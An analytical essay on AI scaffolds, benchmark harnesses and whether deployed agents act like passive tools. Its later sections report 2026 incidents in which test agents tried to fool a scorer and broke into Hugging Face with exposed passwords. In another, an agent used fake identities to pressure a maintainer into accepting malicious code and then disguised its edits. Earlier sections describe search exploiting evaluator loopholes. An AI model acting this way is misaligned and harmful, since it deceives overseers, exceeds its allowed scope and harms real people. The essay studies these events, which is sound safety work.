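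If the model chose one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting would make errors more likely. If it chose the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, the right move would be first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time, and one such error could end the whole run.

The strategy was also in the prompt, so the model never had to plan anything. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known procedure reliably, which they did convincingly. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents proposed and voted on ways to divide up the work. But many real tasks have no obvious division into tiny steps with one right answer each.

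### What the model remembers between moves

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, like Codex, shortens the history when it gets long (compaction). These are the scores on the semi-private games at four settings for how much the model reasons, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

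| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model also began to lose its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens.

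OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score. But tests of Astra by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, support the explanation.

The model was the same in both harnesses, so the result clearly shows what a scaffold can contribute. One could object that the adapter adds nothing and the Standard harness handicaps the model, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats all companies' models alike, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models. The Provider Adapter contains no planner, critic or search, so the result is evidence for the value of good memory, not of elaborate design in general.

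Rodionov kept the model fixed and compared four scaffolds built around Codex, which gives the model a command shell, files and Python. The general scaffold had no instructions specific to ARC-AGI-3. The second told the model to stop and report whenever it was unsure, but no person read the reports, and a script told the model to continue. The third also had the script restart the level after each "game over". The specialized scaffold went further, sorting past observations by level and attempt and requiring the model to keep a written account of how the game worked.

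| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Stop and report | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| Scripted restarts | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Specialized | 53.2% | 97.9% |

None of the scaffolds supplied extra rules or solutions. The general agent could have organized its own files or followed the same restart policy, but it did better when the scaffold handled these tasks. The better scaffolds also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The results are averages of two or three runs on only 25 games.

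Rodionov and OpenAI tested Sol on the same public games, so their results can be roughly compared. At maximum effort, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with its reasoning kept, 89.6% in Rodionov's general scaffold and 97.9% in the specialized one. The comparison isn't controlled, because details such as the limits on actions may have differed. The largest jump came with the general scaffold, which gave the agent a general-purpose workspace where it could save files and write programs.

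The extra instruction to stop and report had little effect on ordinary command-line work, changing average scores on Terminal-Bench by between −1.5 and +2.3 points. More experience in memory didn't always help either. GPT-5.5 did worse on the real maze after seven practice mazes than without practice.

### How well do the skeptic's replies hold up?

A skeptic can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to check or have fixed rules. This is true of AlphaEvolve's problems and the Towers of Hanoi, and ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. The largest gains seem to depend on such conditions.

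But the co-mathematician and Land's system had to submit answers without learning whether they were right. An ARC-AGI-2 solver can test a rule on the example grids, but several rules often fit the examples and give different answers on the new grid. These systems still beat their main models by 29 and 20 points. So a scaffold can add a substantial gain without a good verifier, though both systems needed heavy spending to make up for the lack of one.

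The skeptic can also object that Land's system cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 at its X-High setting. Land blames much of the bill on failed API calls, and the public test cost about half as much. Yet spending more on a single model improved results much less. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as the X-High setting and scored only 1.3 percentage points higher.

In other cases, the scaffold saved money. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter cost less than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness and scored 34 points higher. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model with voting partly because a reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if it had made no errors. The cost objection applies to Land's system and probably to the co-mathematician, but not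 to scaffolds in general.

The skeptic's best reply is that the next model often catches up without the scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, about four months after the co-mathematician reached 48%. That is OpenAI's own figure, and the test conditions may have differed, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Land also expects the gap between combined systems and their best single model to narrow, and says newer models had already begun to narrow it at a fraction of the cost.

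However, a new model can also be used inside the scaffold. In Rodionov's experiment, the specialized scaffold's advantage fell from 26 points with GPT-5.5 to 8 points with Sol. Sol had much less room to improve, so the smaller advantage doesn't necessarily mean the scaffold was becoming obsolete. The specialized scaffold recovered 35% of the points that the general one missed with GPT-5.5, and 79% with Sol. Its price-weighted token use also fell, from nearly seven times the general scaffold's to 1.7 times.

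On ARC-AGI-3, the newer model Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, below the 89.6% that the older Sol scored in Rodionov's general scaffold. Astra played the semi-private games and Sol the public ones, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because Sol did badly on both sets in the official harness (7.8% and 13.3%).

Better models are likely to replace scaffolds that mainly provide instructions on how to think, but less likely to replace those that provide access to past work or a program that measures whether a new design is faster.

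### When search finds the verifier's mistakes

More search can be harmful if the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, about 67% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of them are. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate verifier. Making more attempts doesn't improve these percentages, because the number of accepted wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of right ones.

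The danger is greater when the score guides the search, as in AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a finite number of points, a function that is positive at those points and negative between them still gets a good score. Rewriting programs and keeping those with the highest scores is enough to produce such exploits, without any intention to cheat.

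A flawed verifier can look reliable until a search tries many candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole in the verifier, ten attempts will almost never reveal it. But if only one candidate in a million is a real solution, and both kinds get a perfect score, a search that continues until it finds a perfect score will end at the loophole 99% of the time.

Language models acting as reviewers have the same weakness. The co-mathematician's agents must revise a report until the reviewers accept it. When an agent can't repair a flawed proof, it sometimes keeps rewriting the proof until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. *AI co-mathematician* calls this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and says it is relatively rare, but the resulting proofs can be hard for people to untangle too. In other cases, the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round.

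Land's judges also rejected some correct answers for being unusual. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the new grid added walls that blocked it. A few attempts handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers and chose the majority's answer. The system failed this way on 17 grids, even though it had a correct attempt for each.

Stricter checking can close many loopholes. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve find a construction, asked Deep Think to prove a formula for its size, and compared the formula with sizes they had computed. AlphaProof then turned the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. This worked only because the proof was fairly simple. When they moved from three dimensions to four, the proofs became too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check them by hand.

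A search that ends at a loophole in the verifier may look from the outside like the failure of a weak agent. More attempts can help a weak agent if the verifier is sound, but an agent that is exploiting a flaw needs a better verifier before it gets more attempts.

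## Are deployed agents close to passive tools?

Even if every premise of the skeptical argument were true, deployed agents would not necessarily be passive, because a system can do a job badly and still make its own decisions. The agent that wrote a faulty restart script in 2023 was very unreliable, but it chose to install cron and to test its work by stopping processes, and it did both without being told to.

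### Tools and agents differ by one instruction

The usual distinction between tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

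Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can leave out the acting wherever they can separate it from the calculating. He thought people should picture even very advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all software already worked that way and a program that only reports its results has no reason to deceive anybody.

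The minimal loop fits this description well. The model writes a command, and the scaffold can either print it for a person or run it. Switching between the two takes about one line of code. This supports Karnofsky, since a developer can always leave that line out, but it also means that anyone else can add it back.

Karnofsky's tool works from fixed data, and if it needs more, it recommends how to get it. A model in a loop instead gets new data in every cycle, but a person or a program has to run its commands first. A person can do that and paste in the results, as people do with chatbots. But one request to a coding agent can lead to hundreds of commands, and in tool mode a person has to handle each one.

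### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people are unlikely to keep approving each action for long, because doing so limits the speed of the whole system. Suppose a job takes 200 commands. If the model needs 5 seconds for each command and a person needs 20 to approve it, the job takes 83 minutes with approvals and 17 without. Approvals make a larger relative difference as models get faster. If the model were twice as fast, the supervised job would still take 75 minutes, while the unsupervised one would take about 8.

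The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs, and at first they chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people limited themselves to preparing openings.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so in principle it should never do worse than one. This makes the big assumption that the agent has learned when not to act. Still, current models owe some of their skill at planning and recovery to training in a loop.

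*Tools want to become agents* also suggests that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan might be to let the AI do the work, since the AI is itself one of the available resources.

Karnofsky anticipated the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. He may be right about the remedy, but he didn't dispute the prediction, which has come true. Companies now advertise their agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that companies build agents because their customers want them.

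### Four observable criteria

Disputes over whether a system really has goals tend to go nowhere. These questions are easier to answer from a record of what it did:

1. **Does it choose subgoals?** A person states the end, and the system picks the intermediate aims and changes them as results come in.
2. **Does it act without approval of each step?**
3. **Does it persist past obstacles?** When one route fails, it tries another.
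4. **Does it cause effects nobody requested?**

Very simple things can meet any one of these criteria. Google Maps chooses the turns on the way to a destination, a thermostat switches on the heating without asking, a mail program resends a message that didn't go through, and a pesticide kills bees as a side effect. But a system that chooses subgoals, acts on them and persists can reach its target in a way its user never considered, which none of these can do. The pesticide example shows that unrequested effects aren't in themselves a sign of agency, but they matter most to people other than the user.

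An ordinary coding agent meets the first three criteria, at least when its user hasn't asked to approve every command. It decides which files to read and which commands to run, and it seldom returns a problem to the user when its tools fail. Limits on file and network access make it a restricted agent, but it still chooses its own actions within those limits.

### A weak scaffold can make a strong agent

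In the controlled comparisons, an elaborate scaffold often added little to a minimal loop, at least for software repairs. If both complete most of the tasks, the natural explanation for the small difference is that the ability is in the model. Skeptics instead take the small difference as evidence that agents can't do much.

Suppose random commands would complete a task once in a million tries, a model in a minimal loop completes it 80% of the time, and an elaborate scaffold raises this to 82%. Measured against random commands, the model in the minimal loop has 19.6 bits of optimization power, and the elaborate scaffold adds 0.04 bits. Judging the agent only by what the scaffold adds would therefore miss nearly all of its optimization power.

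If scaffolds add little, it is also harder to keep models as tools. If a capable agent needed a scaffold that took a team years to build, a company could keep its model close to a tool by not building the scaffold or not releasing it. When 60 lines of code are enough, anyone with access to the model can turn it into an agent. The premise that scaffolds add little is therefore evidence against the conclusion that agents are passive, unless the model is also weak in a bare loop. Skeptics have to establish that weakness separately, which has become hard now that models have time horizons of many hours on self-contained software tasks.

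### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

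In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

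Nobody had given them that subgoal. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents who went looking for help usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to work out the flag for any task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak and found that about 60 were mainly after information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other runs.

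No person approved these steps. The agents developed their own approval system, sending messages to tell others to hold off or to veto a plan. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead.

The agents also looked for workarounds when Hugging Face blocked them as bots or didn't answer requests for private data. By early on July 12 they had reached private repositories and database records and were sharing them on the board.

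In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, but this seldom changed what they did. At least one agent declined to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. In one case, the agent reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

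The agents used the message board, which only let them leave text, to build rough versions of the planners, subagents, reviewers and shared memory found in an elaborate scaffold. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Others invented mailboxes, and later a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. No developer had built this structure for them, but one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had received some training in collaboration, so these habits had some basis in training.

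Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. In the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the figures on motives. The records were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read much of them, and these agents made mistakes that took time to catch. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. OpenAI also chose which dates to investigate and could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

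### Ten runs out of 122

A UK government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
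|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

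By the four criteria, this agent was very different from Google Maps. The person running the test wanted a challenge solved on a simulated network. The agent chose a real project as a way to solve it, worked on that project without approval, and considered a new identity when its existing ones met resistance.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. It left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it had left. The runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is not a good estimate of how often agents do such things, even in tests like this one.

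### How much did the test conditions matter?

OpenAI and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on an unusually persistent internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything, and it hadn't told them to leave real people alone. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents registered that their actions were real and not part of a fictional exercise.

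These are good reasons to doubt that customers' agents often behave this way, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the filters block certain actions only after the agent has chosen its subgoals. An agent with its filters on would presumably still look for another route when its task was impossible, and many of those routes would not involve hacking.

Impossible tasks only partly explain why agents broke the rules. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt left the agent with no apparent solution within the permitted scope, and such tasks probably encourage rule-breaking. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge within the scope and still went outside it. Clear instructions didn't fully solve the problem either. ExploitGym's agents were told to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed that rule at length in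 their reasoning while looking for ways around it.

According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What people still control

In both incidents, people set the original task and the agents never abandoned it. Everything the agents did was an attempt, however misguided, to pass the test, and AISI says the same of its own agents. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the agents chose their own final goals, and in that respect current agents are closer to tools than much writing about them implies.

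People also stopped the agents. A maintainer reviewed the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents did nothing of this kind.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a general theory of AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but spread slowly because organizations had to change how they worked.

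Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, so their argument doesn't depend on agents being weak. A capable system has little power if it has few permissions, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to trust it with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. They also look to established engineering methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

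AISI's incident fits this view fairly well. Ordinary caution worked, and AISI recommends standard security practice as the most effective response. The Hugging Face incident is a harder case, because nobody granted the agents power over its systems. They gained it by using working passwords they found exposed on the internet. Limiting permissions protects people only if the limits hold, and a persistent agent is good at finding gaps in them.

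The timing is also less comforting than the outcomes, because people could end these runs at any moment but had to know there was a reason to. AISI's agents had been acting outside their scope since July 25, three days before anyone noticed. At OpenAI, the agents' heavy use of an internal software store caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated and replaced the store on July 6, which erased an earlier message board. It let the experiments restart the next day, and by the evening of July 8, agents had set up new boards. Most of the attack's coordinators stopped running early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

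Narayanan and Kapoor later put conditions on their position. In late 2025, they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, but that such systems would not be normal if companies deployed them soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Calling AI a tool is therefore partly sensible advice about how to use it, and that advice is not evidence that today's agents are passive.

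### Are unreliable agents safer?

If agents fail at most long tasks, they should fail at long harmful ones too, and some evidence supports this. AISI's agent put a lot of work into deceiving a maintainer and failed. The ExploitGym agents crashed some of their own machines, announced false alarms and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. Clumsiness also made the agents easier to catch, since the outage at OpenAI and the odd traffic at AISI drew people's attention.

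But the protection applies mainly to an agent that works alone and has to get everything right. Suppose an attack has ten stages, an agent has an even chance of getting through each one, and a failure ends its run. Agents that each start from the beginning will need about 1,000 attempts to complete the attack once. If each agent can instead continue from the last completed stage, only about ten runs will fail before the attack succeeds. This assumes that any agent can take over from any other, which is optimistic, but the Hugging Face attack did proceed roughly like this. One agent found the passwords and, a day later, the first way in. Another confirmed it and shared it with the rest, and a third gained much deeper access that afternoon.

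Attackers can also reliably check much of their work, because a password either opens an account or it doesn't. Searching through many attempts works best when each result can be checked reliably.

An agent can do harm even when it fails at its task. Suppose one step in 10,000 damages someone else's property. By the skeptics' own formula for compounding errors, an agent that takes 200 steps will do such damage in about 2% of its runs, or about 200 runs in 10,000. That number depends little on whether the agent completes 90% of its tasks or 10%, as long as it keeps acting, which failing agents usually do.

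A large group of people can be safer than one person because somebody is likely to object. Copies of the same model offer much less of this protection because they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. The few objections on the message board did little to slow the attack.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, when they could have passed the test by submitting the flags they already had. A more reliable group of agents might have found that out on the first evening, and would then have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.
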